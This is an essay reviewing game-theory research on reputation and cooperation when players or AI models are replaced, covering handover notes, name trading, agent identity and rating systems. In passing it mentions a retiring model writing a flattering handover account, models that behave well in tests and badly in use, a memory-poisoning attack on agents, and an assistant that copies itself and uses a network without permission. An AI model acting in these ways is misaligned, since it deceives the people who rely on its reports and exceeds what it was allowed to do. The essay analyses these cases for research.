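Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, show that a single mark, seen only by the next partner, can sustain cooperation if some players are honest by nature. Only players who aren't honest by nature ever earn a mark, and they defect in their last round anyway, so the best reply to a marked player is to defect. In the chain game, by contrast, a player can learn nothing from an earlier B about what will happen to him next.

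Suppose cheating a cooperator brings 1.5 and mutual cooperation brings 1. If at least half of all players are honest, the others cooperate with unmarked partners in the first of their two rounds. If a third or fewer are honest, none of the others do. If marks always disappear before the next meeting, the others defect whatever the share of honest players. The mark is useful because it reveals the character of a player who has not been replaced. If a new model had taken over the marked agent, partners could not be sure that the mark still applied.

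### Learning the past from a predecessor

Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, study lasting organizations in which one manager replaces another. A manager has no direct knowledge of events before his term and relies on cheap talk from his predecessor, meaning messages that nobody can check and that carry no direct penalty if false. Without any communication, the folk theorem fails for many games.

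Communication can replace memory, but if it takes any effort, managers must also care about their successors. A departing manager will be gone before anyone acts on his message, so he won't write it if he is purely selfish, but he may if he gives some weight to his successor's payoffs. Lagunoff and Matsui prove a folk theorem for cases in which the effort is small enough or this altruism is strong enough. The theorem also requires the message to be public, so that the other organizations know what the new manager has heard.

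Lagunoff and Matsui found that altruism may also destroy cooperation that selfish managers could have sustained, unless there is a special pattern of sanctions. The two-seat game suggests one way this could happen. If the younger player refuses the parting gift, the only other witness is the player who is retiring. Punishing the offender would leave the successor with 0 from the next ten rounds, instead of the 8 he gets if he never hears of the refusal. A retiring player who wishes his successor well will therefore say nothing, and the younger player can refuse the gift without being punished.

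The players could instead agree that the offender must compensate the victim's successor, but retiring players would then have a reason to invent offences. In Lagunoff and Matsui's equilibria, some punishments happen long after both the offender and the victim have left, so later managers must know about offences that none of them saw.

A departing player may also gain by misleading his successor. Bhaskar and colleagues consider an owner who sells his firm when he retires. If the firm's value depends on what happened in the past, he will report whichever history brings the highest price. They conjecture that such reports can't make conduct depend on events arbitrarily far back. They also point out that silence can sustain itself. If the other players act only on recent events, a newcomer gains nothing by learning about older ones, so his predecessor has no reason to mention them.

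Cooperation can also fail when players control their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that if players can choose which reports about their past to disclose, and live long enough, they almost always defect in every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they are very patient. Long lifetimes help players in the folk theorems with a full public history, but they do harm here. One likely reason is that even players who usually defect eventually collect enough favourable reports to show a good record.

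### Private messages and repeated mistakes

Messages can also lead to outcomes worse than any that permanent players would accept. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, study dynasties, such as firms or families, whose members each play for one round. Each member cares about his successors and learns about the past only through a private message from his predecessor. If members could see the full history, the game would have the same equilibria as an ordinary repeated game, and no dynasty would average less than it could guarantee itself.

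With private messages and at least three dynasties, almost any feasible outcome can arise under broad conditions, if members care enough about the future. This includes outcomes in which every dynasty gets less than it could secure alone. These worse outcomes arise only if, after some histories, a member cannot convey to his successor something that matters for later play. Members of different dynasties then hold conflicting beliefs about the state of their relations.

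The same authors later showed how this can happen between two nations, which they call France and Germany. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2009), in *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict*, add a third action, war, to the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other wages war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −25, 1 |
| **Defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −8, −5 |
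| **Wages war** | 1, −25 | −5, −8 | −10, −10 |

A nation that always defects never gets less than −8. Yet in one equilibrium, for example, the two nations fight in nine rounds out of ten and cooperate in the tenth, so each averages −8.8.

A French ruler who refuses to fight gets −8 instead of −10, an immediate gain of 2. Germany then punishes France by exploiting it in the next few peaceful rounds, so France gets −1 in each instead of 2. This threat would not keep a permanent ruler at war, because he could defect in every round and average at least −8 whatever Germany did. A succession of rulers can fail to do this because of how each one interprets his predecessor's message.

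Suppose France's ruler refuses to fight and truthfully tells his successor that France is now due for punishment. The successor did not expect this message, and in this equilibrium he considers it far more likely that his predecessor made a mistake in the message than that France broke the agreement. He therefore assumes that relations are normal, keeps fighting, and cooperates in the next peaceful round, when Germany exploits him. He realizes only then that the message was true. He passes the warning on, but his own successor dismisses it too. If the successors believed it, they would protect themselves and the punishment would lose its force.

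The rulers believe a message that the other nation is at fault but doubt one that blames their own. Anderlini and colleagues find this plausible because groups in a long conflict struggle to accept responsibility for it.

The rulers also have public evidence of what happened, but in this equilibrium they ignore it unless it is perfect. This is possible because each ruler sees exactly what both nations do before he writes, so his message could be more accurate than noisy evidence. Perfect evidence or a ban on private messages would rule out such frequent wars.

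Poorer information about current events can have the same effect. If rulers no longer see the other nation's acts directly, but only noisy public evidence of them, a ruler knows nothing about the other side that his successor cannot look up. His message becomes useless, so the successor has to rely on the evidence, and the successor's beliefs about past play are correct in every respect that affects payoffs. As long as nobody randomizes, neither nation can then average less than −8.

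These results show only what can happen. Equilibria in which messages convey the whole truth also exist, but they require readers to consider one mistaken message infinitely less likely than any number of mistaken acts, a belief Anderlini and colleagues regard as far from natural. Mistaken memories can also be useful, since the threat of a very bad outcome sometimes sustains cooperation among players who would otherwise be too impatient. Still, Anderlini and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which word of mouth did more than access to the historical record to perpetuate conventions, both good and bad.

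### One act that everyone can see

People may not need a complete record if they all know about a few important events. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models a line of players who each choose once and deal with both the player before and the player after. A player gets only an unreliable signal of what his predecessor did, but occasionally there is a prominent player whose choice all later players can see.

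Suppose a player who cooperates gets 1 from each neighbour who also cooperates and −2 from each who does not, while a player who refuses gets 0. A player who is sure that his predecessor did not cooperate can get at most −1 by cooperating, so he refuses too. Distrust can then persist for generations, because players who expect bad conduct interpret unclear signals as evidence of it, which discourages the next player from cooperating.

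A prominent player can break this pattern by cooperating. His successor knows that he cooperated, and gains by cooperating too if the player after that is at least one-third likely to cooperate. That later player also saw the prominent player cooperate, which makes him more likely to cooperate himself. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of Nelson Mandela, who presented the 1995 World Cup to South Africa's rugby team while wearing its jersey, long a symbol of apartheid. The effect may fade, because each later player is less sure that the one before him cooperated.

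This answers only part of the problem. In Acemoglu and Jackson's game, a player who expects his neighbours to cooperate wants to cooperate too, but in the chain game he would rather choose B. Suppose the hundredth player's choice of A stayed visible permanently, while every other choice stayed visible for only one move. The next player would still do best to choose B, for the same reasons as before. The hundredth player would foresee this and choose B himself. A visible act can help a group move from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it cannot replace the incentives that disappear when the record is too short.

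### Notes from a retiring model to its successor

An operator replacing the model behind an agent may ask the old model to write handover notes for the new one. These notes resemble the messages in these theories. Suppose the shopkeeper in Anthropic's office had overcharged a customer, who then stopped paying in advance. The old model might admit the mistake in its notes. If the new model thought the admission was inaccurate, it would treat the customer's caution as unprovoked and might record it that way for the next model.

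The old model will have no future dealings of its own to protect, so whether it writes an honest account depends on its training and instructions. The operator may prefer a flattering account, especially if it plans to sell the business.

Operators could reduce these risks by letting trading partners read the notes and by storing the notes alongside a log that neither model can edit. The log would have to go back far enough to show what led up to each dispute. Otherwise the new model might see that a customer had withheld payment without seeing that the shop had overcharged him first.

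## The view that reputation can belong to a name whose holder changes

A third view of cooperation under replacement holds that a reputation can belong to something that outlasts the people behind it, such as a firm, an office or a brand. For example, a shopkeeper who plans to sell his business when he retires has a reason to treat his last customers well, because a buyer will pay more for a name that people trust.

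### A name with a resale value

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, gave a simple model of the idea. Each seller does business for one round. If a customer trusts him, he earns 1 by honouring that trust and 2 by abusing it. A seller with no past and no future would abuse it, so nobody would trust him.

Kreps then adds a name, which each seller can buy from his predecessor for a price *p* and sell to his successor. Customers trust a seller as long as no holder of his name has ever abused that trust, and after an abuse the name is worthless. A seller who buys the name and honours trust gets −*p* + 1 + *p*, or 1, while one who abuses trust gets 2 − *p*. A seller who has bought the name therefore honours trust if it costs more than 1.

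The same reasoning works if sellers discount the future. Suppose the resale money comes one round later and is worth 0.9 of its face value. Honouring trust is better than abusing it if the price is at least 1.11, and the name is worth buying if the price is at most 10. Competing buyers would bid the price up to 10, which is also the discounted value to a permanent owner of earning 1 per round for ever. A seller who serves only one round therefore has as much to lose by abusing trust as a permanent owner does.

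The sale serves the same purpose as the parting gift in the two-seat game, but it doesn't require staggered terms. Two players who retire on the same day can both sell their names if someone wants to buy them. Customers need to know only whether anyone has ever abused the name, but the record of any abuse must be permanent.

The arrangement still depends on holders expecting to be able to sell the name. If they believe that nobody will buy it, they have no reason to protect it, so customers have no reason to trust it and the name becomes worthless. The same would happen if people knew who the last holder would be, because he would have no one to sell to.

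### When customers cannot see the sale

In Kreps's model, customers learn nothing about a seller's character, because every seller would cheat if the name were cheap enough. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, distinguish this kind of reputation, which is a belief about how a seller will choose to act, from a belief about his hidden type, such as his skill. They consider a mixture of the two more realistic.

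Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, studied such a mixture. His 1999 version already had sellers of different types, but he added the choice of effort only in the later one, as Vial and Zurita (2013) recount in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*. In the 2002 model, each seller works for two rounds. Good sellers succeed with a fixed probability, while opportunists succeed only to the extent that they make an effort. Customers pay in advance and can see a name's past results, but not whether the name has changed hands.

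If sellers cannot trade names, an opportunist makes no effort in his last round. If they can, a success in that round gives him a good name to sell. The name's price equals the extra income it would bring a younger seller who keeps it, so young and old sellers have the same incentive to work.

Trade also makes a good name less informative. Suppose half of all sellers are good, good ones succeed 80 per cent of the time, and a success is worth 1 to a customer. If opportunists made no effort, customers would pay 0.5 more for a seller with one success than for a new name, because only a good seller could have succeeded. Once good and opportunistic newcomers buy such names in equal proportion, the premium falls to 0.33. Trade therefore gives older sellers an incentive to make an effort, which they lacked before, but may weaken that incentive for younger ones.

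Good sellers cannot keep opportunists out of the market for good names by outbidding them. If only good sellers bought good names, customers would pay a high premium for them. An opportunist would then value such a name more than a good seller would, because his prospects without it are worse.

An early version of Tadelis's paper finds that the market for names always operates if customers can't see changes of ownership, but can collapse if those changes are public. A customer who knows that a name has been sold will judge the new owner by what he knows of new owners in general, so the old record is worth little to a buyer. In Kreps's model, a name keeps its value even when customers know about the sale, because they trust the holder's incentive to protect it, and each new holder has the same incentive. Similarly, the announcement of a new AI model could erase trust based on the old model's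 character without affecting trust based on what the operator stands to lose.

Selling names can give retiring owners a reason to work, but it isn't always beneficial. Marvel and Ye (2008) found that successful firms earn smaller premiums while active if they can sell their trademarks later. When firms discount the future, everyone is worse off than without such sales.

### Reputation as a belief about a hidden type

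Even a small doubt about a firm's type can change how it behaves. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the subject, consider a firm that meets a new customer in each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customized product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
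| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort, so in a single round it chooses low effort and the customer buys the standard product. A customer prefers the customized product only if she thinks high effort is at least 50 per cent likely.

Now suppose customers see a 1 per cent chance that the firm is of a committed type that always exerts high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate this type. Each time the firm exerts high effort when a customer thought it less than 50 per cent likely, the probability customers give to the committed type at least doubles, from 1 per cent to 2, then 4. After six such surprises it is at least 64 per cent, and every later customer buys the customized product. The firm gives up a payoff of 1 in at most six rounds and then gets 2 instead of 1 in all the others. A patient firm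 will find this worthwhile, unless it can do better some other way.

This calculation assumes that customers see the effort itself. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation eventually fades if the same firm stays for ever and customers see only noisy results. Suppose high effort leads to a good result 90 per cent of the time and low effort 50 per cent of the time. Customers who are 99.99 per cent sure that the firm is committed will still be 99.95 per cent sure after a bad result, so an occasional lapse barely damages the firm's reputation. But over many rounds the lapses leave a pattern in the results, and customers almost certainly learn that the firm is ordinary.

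At the outset, a patient firm can still expect a high average payoff, because the decline may come too late to matter much to it, but customers in the distant future fare worse. Cripps and colleagues also point out that an observer may not know how old a relationship is, so the decline may already have happened. They suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to keep renewing doubt about a player's type.

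### How unseen replacement keeps doubt alive

Replacement is one source of such doubt. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *r* that a new holder takes over the name without anyone noticing, and that he comes from the same pool as the first holder. Customers revise their belief in the light of the latest result and then allow for a possible change:

next belief = (1 − *r*) × updated belief + *r* × starting belief.

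If a customer's updated belief that the holder is good is 0.95, *r* is 0.2 and the starting belief is 0.3, her next belief is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.82. With the same *r* and starting belief, her next belief always stays between 0.06 and 0.86, whatever the record, so even a name with a terrible record has some chance of recovery.

The upper limit on trust preserves the holder's incentive to work. Suppose a good holder produces good results 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent of the time, and customers pay a price equal to the chance of a good result. The table compares a name that customers trust at 0.82 with one whose holder is never replaced and that customers trust almost completely.

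| | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.82, *r* = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Belief 0.9999, *r* = 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the holder has something to lose in every round, while in the second a bad result leaves him no worse off, to two decimal places. Mailath and Samuelson prove that, with replacement, a competent firm can be willing to make high effort in every round if the cost of effort is low enough. They assume that customers respond only to their current belief, which rules out punishments that depend on older events. Surprisingly, a competent firm may therefore benefit from its customers' constant fear that an incompetent firm has replaced it.

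Unseen replacement also makes punishment harder when customers can see effort directly. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from Phelan (2006), customers who see high effort after an offence conclude that a firm committed to high effort has replaced the offender. They return at once, so the offender can regain their trust with one good act. The model still has an equilibrium, but in it ordinary firms build up their reputations and then exploit them at unpredictable times.

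### The limits on patience and replacement

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, calculated a lower bound on the payoff of a long-run player who can be replaced without others seeing it. The bound holds at the start and after every history, so it applies even to a player who has just had a long run of bad luck.

How good the guarantee is depends on the quantity

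*D* = (1 − *δ*) ln(1/(*rm*)) + ln(1/(1 − *r*)),

where *δ* is the discount factor, *m* is the starting belief in the committed type and ln is the natural logarithm. The smaller *D* is, the closer the guarantee comes to the payoff the player could get by committing himself publicly in advance, which is 2 in the product game. If customers see effort directly, the guaranteed average in that game is 2 × (1 − *D*/ln 2). With a starting belief of 0.3, it works out as follows:

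| Replacement probability per round | Guarantee if *δ* = 0.99 | Guarantee if *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.001 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.35 |

Frequent replacement weakens the guarantee because customers can soon infer little about the name's current holder from an earlier holder's good conduct. With no replacement, the belief in a committed type can sink so low that no fixed level of patience is enough to restore it. For the guarantee to approach 2, *δ* must approach 1 and *r* must approach 0, but *r* must not fall so fast that (1 − *δ*) ln(1/*r*) stays large. Because of the logarithm, this is a mild condition on replacement, and patience matters more. With a *δ* of 0.9, no replacement rate raises the guarantee above 1, which the firm can secure anyway by making low effort.

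Ekmekci and colleagues note that their conditions hold when players interact very often. If an AI agent makes 100 sales a day and changes models once a year, the chance of replacement is about 1 in 36,500 per sale, and its operator has little reason to value the next sale less than the current one. It is harder to ensure that customers neither see the change nor know when to expect it. Customers know when to doubt the record if the operator publishes a retirement date, but not if it updates the model silently.

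People can also renew customers' doubt deliberately. In Bar-Isaac's *Something to Prove* (2004), an established professional who works alone cannot credibly promise to work hard, because customers already know how good he is. If he hires juniors of unknown ability, customers can again learn something from the firm's results. The juniors work to build their own reputations and for a chance to take over the firm, and the senior works so that he has a good firm to sell them.

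In other cases, customers decide when to replace the holder. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who can keep a politician or draw a new one from a pool of good and opportunistic candidates. If the work is easy, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work, but in others some still shirk in the long run. If these conditions are too weak to keep opportunists working, voters in every equilibrium eventually find a good politician and keep that politician forever. Customers can't keep a good model this way if their supplier retires every model on a schedule, however well it has behaved.

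### Developer, model family and account

An AI agent has several names. A customer of Anthropic's shop could attach the agent's record to Anthropic, to the Claude Sonnet family of models or to the account called Claudius. Each name outlasted the individual model, but the names differ in what a customer can infer from a good record about future conduct and in who is harmed when that record is spoiled.

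| Bearer of the record | What carries over to a new model | Who loses if the name is spoiled | What the name can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, training methods and policies | The developer, across all its products | The instructions and tools that operators add |
| Model family | Some of the training, and the brand | The developer, mainly in that product line | Differences between versions |
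| Deployed account | Customers, order history and often instructions | The operator | A change of the model behind it |

The developer fits Kreps's argument best because it expects to earn money from later models, which gives it a reason to care how a model behaves just before retirement. The model need not care about the name, provided that the developer can shape the model's conduct through training and supervision. That condition is the argument's weak point, since a developer that wants a reliable model may still fail to produce one.

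The account is the most specific guide to how the shop treats its customers. Its operator can lose regular customers or the price the business would sell for as a going concern, so the account can work like a shop's name. But the operator may abandon an account with a bad record and open another, as the poor performers in Vial and Zurita's model do. This possibility is central to the sceptical view of AI agents. A family name gives weaker protection than an account or a shop's name. How much a customer can learn from it depends on how closely one version resembles the next, which researchers have to measure.

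A customer can combine these records. The developer's record is a sensible basis for the starting belief in the updating formula, which is her opinion of whoever might take over. If Anthropic's earlier models had behaved well enough to justify a starting belief of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the belief in the worked case would be 0.92 instead of 0.82. The difference is larger when she knows that a new model has arrived, because she then has to fall back on the starting belief, which is 0.8 or 0.3 depending on the developer's record. Announcing a replacement therefore shifts much of the reputation from the agent to its developer.

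### Proposals for identifying AI agents

These comparisons assume that a customer can tell which agent she dealt with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will often be difficult. In their example, a user lets an assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, investigators find that the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

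Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity separates the AI agents themselves into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They consider thin identity insufficient because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. If the law could punish only Walmart when an employee committed a violent crime, the employee would have less reason to refrain. They therefore want penalties that directly affect an AI agent's ability to reach its goals, whether or not the agent is conscious.

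The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. This provides thin identity, since every certified action can be traced to a registered owner.

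Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge over time. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would have reason to share control only with agents that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. The survivors would act consistently and respond to the threat of damages. Other scholars have drawn the opposite conclusion about businesses run by algorithms. Lynn LoPucki, for example, wanted to ban them because he thought they would be useful mainly for crime.

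An A-corp would be well suited to a shared record. Its certificate, assets and debts would remain when a new model became its manager, and partners could still hold it responsible for the old manager's breaches. But a manager facing retirement would protect those assets only if it expected its successor to pursue the same goals. Otherwise it would have the same incentive to defect as a player in the last round of a repeated game. The human owner would still want to preserve the A-corp's value, so the scheme would depend on the owner's supervision at the point where Arbel and colleagues expect supervision to be weakest.

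### When one member spends what the others earned

When several members share a name, one can take the whole gain from cheating while all of them bear the loss. In Kreps's model, only one seller holds the name at a time, so a seller who cheats loses its entire resale value. Suppose instead that 20 sellers own equal shares in a name worth 10, and each can gain 1 by abusing a customer's trust. A seller who destroys the name loses only 0.5, so he cheats. With five owners, he would lose 2 and stay honest.

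The problem is serious for developers, since thousands of operators may build agents on one model. An operator who instructs his agent to deceive customers keeps the profit, while much of the blame may fall on the developer and on honest operators. A single bad agent may hardly affect a large developer's reputation, so the developer has little reason to investigate it.

Human organizations limit this danger by giving someone a large stake in the name and the power to discipline its users. A franchise owner can expel a careless branch, and a developer can close an abusive operator's account. The record must then identify the account as well as the developer, so that customers can tell a bad operator from a bad model. Thin identity would help by stopping the operator from hiding behind the developer's name.

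Part of the objection is also weaker for copies of one model than for people. When one employee cheats, his colleagues can fairly complain if customers distrust them for it, because they are different people. But when two agents have the same weights, instructions and tools, what one does is good evidence of what the other would do in the same situation. If one cheats, customers can reasonably distrust both, and it would be a mistake to treat the other as having a clean record.

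## The view that reputation cannot discipline AI agents

The theories so far depend on a bad record harming somebody. Sceptics doubt that this holds for AI agents, because an agent may not mind losing its good name, and its controller can quickly give it another. Some conclude that people should stop relying on ratings of agents altogether. Others think ratings can work if the controller also has money at stake.

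### Eight conditions for a working reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, make the broadest case that reputation cannot discipline AI agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe what someone does, reward or punish them, and record the result, and the record affects who will trust them with more work. The loop depends on eight conditions, which they collect from economics, biology and computer science. They argue that four features of agents built on language models break all eight.

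| Condition | What it requires | Features that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply to it | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct helps to predict future conduct | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Memory | Both the rated party and its community remember the past | Detachable memory, easy copying |
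| Observability | Others see conduct or receive reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Sanction sensitivity | The rated party finds a bad reputation costly | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new identity is expensive | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

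An agent has no fixed boundary because its operator can replace any of its parts without changing its name. A few lines of instructions can also give the same model a different persona. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.

Using a model does not change its weights, so anything an agent learns from a punishment survives only in the current conversation or in notes that someone else can edit. An agent told that it had been to jail might express remorse, but it would lose the lesson when its operator cleared the conversation. An operator can also delete a disgraced agent and start an identical one within seconds.

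The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has separate personality states that may not remember one another's actions. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score. Courts have never settled which personality state should be held responsible for a crime or a contract, and those states at least share a body, which an agent doesn't have.

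These features make ratings easy to abuse. An operator can earn good ratings with one model and then replace it with a worse one under the same name. He can abandon a name with a bad record, or run a modified copy of an agent that people trust. He can also have an agent complete many tiny jobs in a few hours, then use its score to win one large job and cheat on it. Hu and colleagues think ratings are then worse than useless, because they encourage customers to take bigger risks and they draw attention away from operators, whom governments could regulate.

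### Rules in place of ratings

Hu and colleagues would instead constrain agents before they do harm. A cryptographic proof would tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so any change would cancel its old ratings and trigger a new evaluation. Monitoring software would compare the agent's conduct with its declared specification in real time and restrict or shut down the agent if it deviated. They admit that they have not settled how small a change should count, and that agents and monitors may end up in an arms race.

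Such rules can replace reputation only where someone can state in advance what an agent must not do. A third party could hold a customer's prepayment to Anthropic's shop until the goods arrived, which would prevent theft. Rules against careless advice or a poor choice of suppliers are much harder to write, and customers often learn of such faults from other customers. Hu and colleagues also warn that some models behave well in tests and badly in use. This problem affects evaluation in advance at least as much as it affects ratings.

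They answer several objections. One is that companies have reputations even though they also lack bodies. They reply that people bear the consequences of a company's conduct, since shareholders lose money and executives may face prosecution. They say reviews work for goods sold online because manufacturers are liable for defects and the goods are stable. Even if models become more reliable, they argue, that reliability will belong to one configuration, which an operator can still replace. Models that keep learning might remember punishments better, but would be less predictable. Human character changes too, they say, but nobody can copy a person or restore an earlier version of him. They also deny that their analogy trivializes mental illness, because it compares problems of governance, not experiences.

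Another objection is that the law could hold operators responsible. Hu and colleagues accept this for today's services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate tasks to other agents, because the person at the start of a long chain may understand and control little of what follows. It would fail for agents with no owner, such as abandoned agents that are still running.

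Hu and colleagues' answer about companies weakens their case. If a company's reputation works because people lose money when it suffers, an agent's reputation can work the same way as long as somebody earns money from the agent. The strength of their case then depends largely on how many agents nobody earns money from. They expect such agents to become more common but do not estimate their number.

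### Replacement between rounds

Hu and colleagues argue that if someone replaces an agent between rounds, there is no reason to invest in its reputation. The theory of overlapping generations shows that replacement alone does not remove that reason. Players in the two-seat game, the chain game and Kreps's market for names all have limited terms, but they can still have a reason to behave well if later players know what happened earlier.

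In all three cases, however, the player benefits from what others do after he has acted. A model that its operator retires before anyone can respond gets no such benefit, unless its training gave it goals that extend beyond its term. Hu and colleagues are right about self-interested models that serve for one round, and about longer-serving ones that all retire on the same day. But their argument does not apply to a long-serving model whose term overlaps with those of its partners, or to an operator who keeps trading after retiring the model.

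An agent that forgets a punishment cannot learn from it, but its partners can still consult the record, and its operator can remember the punishment on its behalf. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. This is a reason to keep the record outside the agent's memory, where its users cannot change it.

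### Whether an agent must feel a sanction

Hu and colleagues hold that exclusion must hurt an agent to deter it, citing research in which social exclusion activated a part of the brain that also responds to physical pain. They conclude that punishment cannot deter an agent if it changes nothing inside the agent. But a bad record can also work by leading others to avoid the agent, or by reducing what its controller earns.

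Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe a working service called Cairn, which shows how the first of these might operate. Agents look up the ratings of tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and add their own ratings afterwards. A rating loses half its weight in three days. In simulations, some agents answered correctly for a while and wrongly from then on, and Cairn identified 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended. When other agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, an agent that Cairn had identified received little work until its bad ratings faded. It then received more work, answered wrongly and lost its standing again.

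The simulated agents felt nothing and did not reform, but the ratings still protected the others. A record deters misconduct only if whoever decides how the agent behaves expects to lose something when it behaves badly. An operator who earns a fee for each job has something to lose. Even an ownerless agent could, if it had to pay for its own computing and was trying to keep running.

Exclusion can also be too strict. When the simulated agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, they collected no further evidence about low-rated agents. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well it identified liars, Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.07 under this rule.

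Hu and colleagues would reply that the controller can delete an excluded agent and start an identical one under a new name. This is their strongest point, and it depends on how much the controller loses by switching to a new name, not on what the agent feels or remembers.

### Cheap names and the dues of newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large online community. In each round, random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with *g* and *l* both equal to 1, as in the two-seat game. After each round, a fixed share of players, *α*, leaves and newcomers replace them. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, and everyone can look up the full history of every name.

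If players cannot change their names, this turnover does little harm. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous round, and defect against anyone who did not. Everyone then has a reason to cooperate as long as no more than half the players leave each round. With lower turnover, the arrangement still works when players occasionally make mistakes.

A player who can change names freely can cheat and then return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. Grim trigger, in which everyone permanently stops cooperating after a single defection, would remove this temptation, but in a large community someone would soon defect by mistake or out of malice.

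A sturdier arrangement treats newcomers worse. They cooperate when they meet established players, who sometimes defect. Suppose that 10 per cent of players leave each round, and that established players defect in 58.5 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then averages −0.05 in his first round, while an established player averages 1.06. A player who changes his name therefore loses 1.11 in the next round, if he is still there. He has a 90 per cent chance of staying, so his expected loss is 1, the same as his gain from cheating.

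The dues are wasteful, because a newcomer who is cheated loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. If the community is large and mistakes are rare, the average payoff falls from 1 to about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

or 0.95 in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in such a community. Honest newcomers have to suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

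More newcomers mean more waste. If they made up 20 per cent of players instead of 10, the average would fall to 0.89. Hu and colleagues' proposal to cancel an agent's ratings whenever its configuration changes would add to this waste, because honest operators would become newcomers again at every upgrade. It would also give an operator who planned to upgrade tomorrow less to lose by cheating today. A record that marked the change but kept the operator's past would reduce both problems.

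Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for names. A fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Players could instead post a deposit that they forfeit only if they cheat, but a central authority would have to decide who had cheated.

Their preferred remedy is to give each person one special name for life in each community. An intermediary would check that the person had not applied before, then certify the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method similar to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Others would distrust anyone who used an ordinary name, so nearly everyone could cooperate without revealing who they were. For AI agents, the intermediary would probably have to issue these names to owners, because it has no obvious way to count the agents.

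### When a good name is worth destroying

In Friedman and Resnick's model, everyone gains the same amount by cheating. But an agent with a better reputation usually handles more business, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models this problem.

An agent's reputation has two parts. Its level, *F*, reflects how well customers rate it, and its maturity, *M*, reflects how much evidence supports the rating. Both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in each round. The numerical examples use

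*v* = √(*F* × *M*).

An agent with a level of 0.9 attracts a volume of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9.

In each round the agent, or whoever controls it, can serve customers honestly or cheat them. If it is honest, it earns a fee *f* on each unit of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a share *θ* of the business, pays a cost *k* to recover from the scandal and starts again with a poor reputation. It chooses the option worth more over its whole future.

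The comparison is simplest when reputations change so slowly that they are almost fixed. Spending on quality then brings no benefit, so an honest agent spends nothing and earns *fv* in every round. Honesty wins if

*fv*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *θv* − *k* + *N*,

where *δ* is the discount factor and *N* is the present value of trading under the new name. The baseline has a fee of 0.06, a share of 0.7 that the agent can take, a recovery cost of 0.05 and a volume of only 0.01 after a restart. With a *δ* of 0.9, *N* is about 0.005, and the two options are worth:

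| Volume of business | Honesty | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

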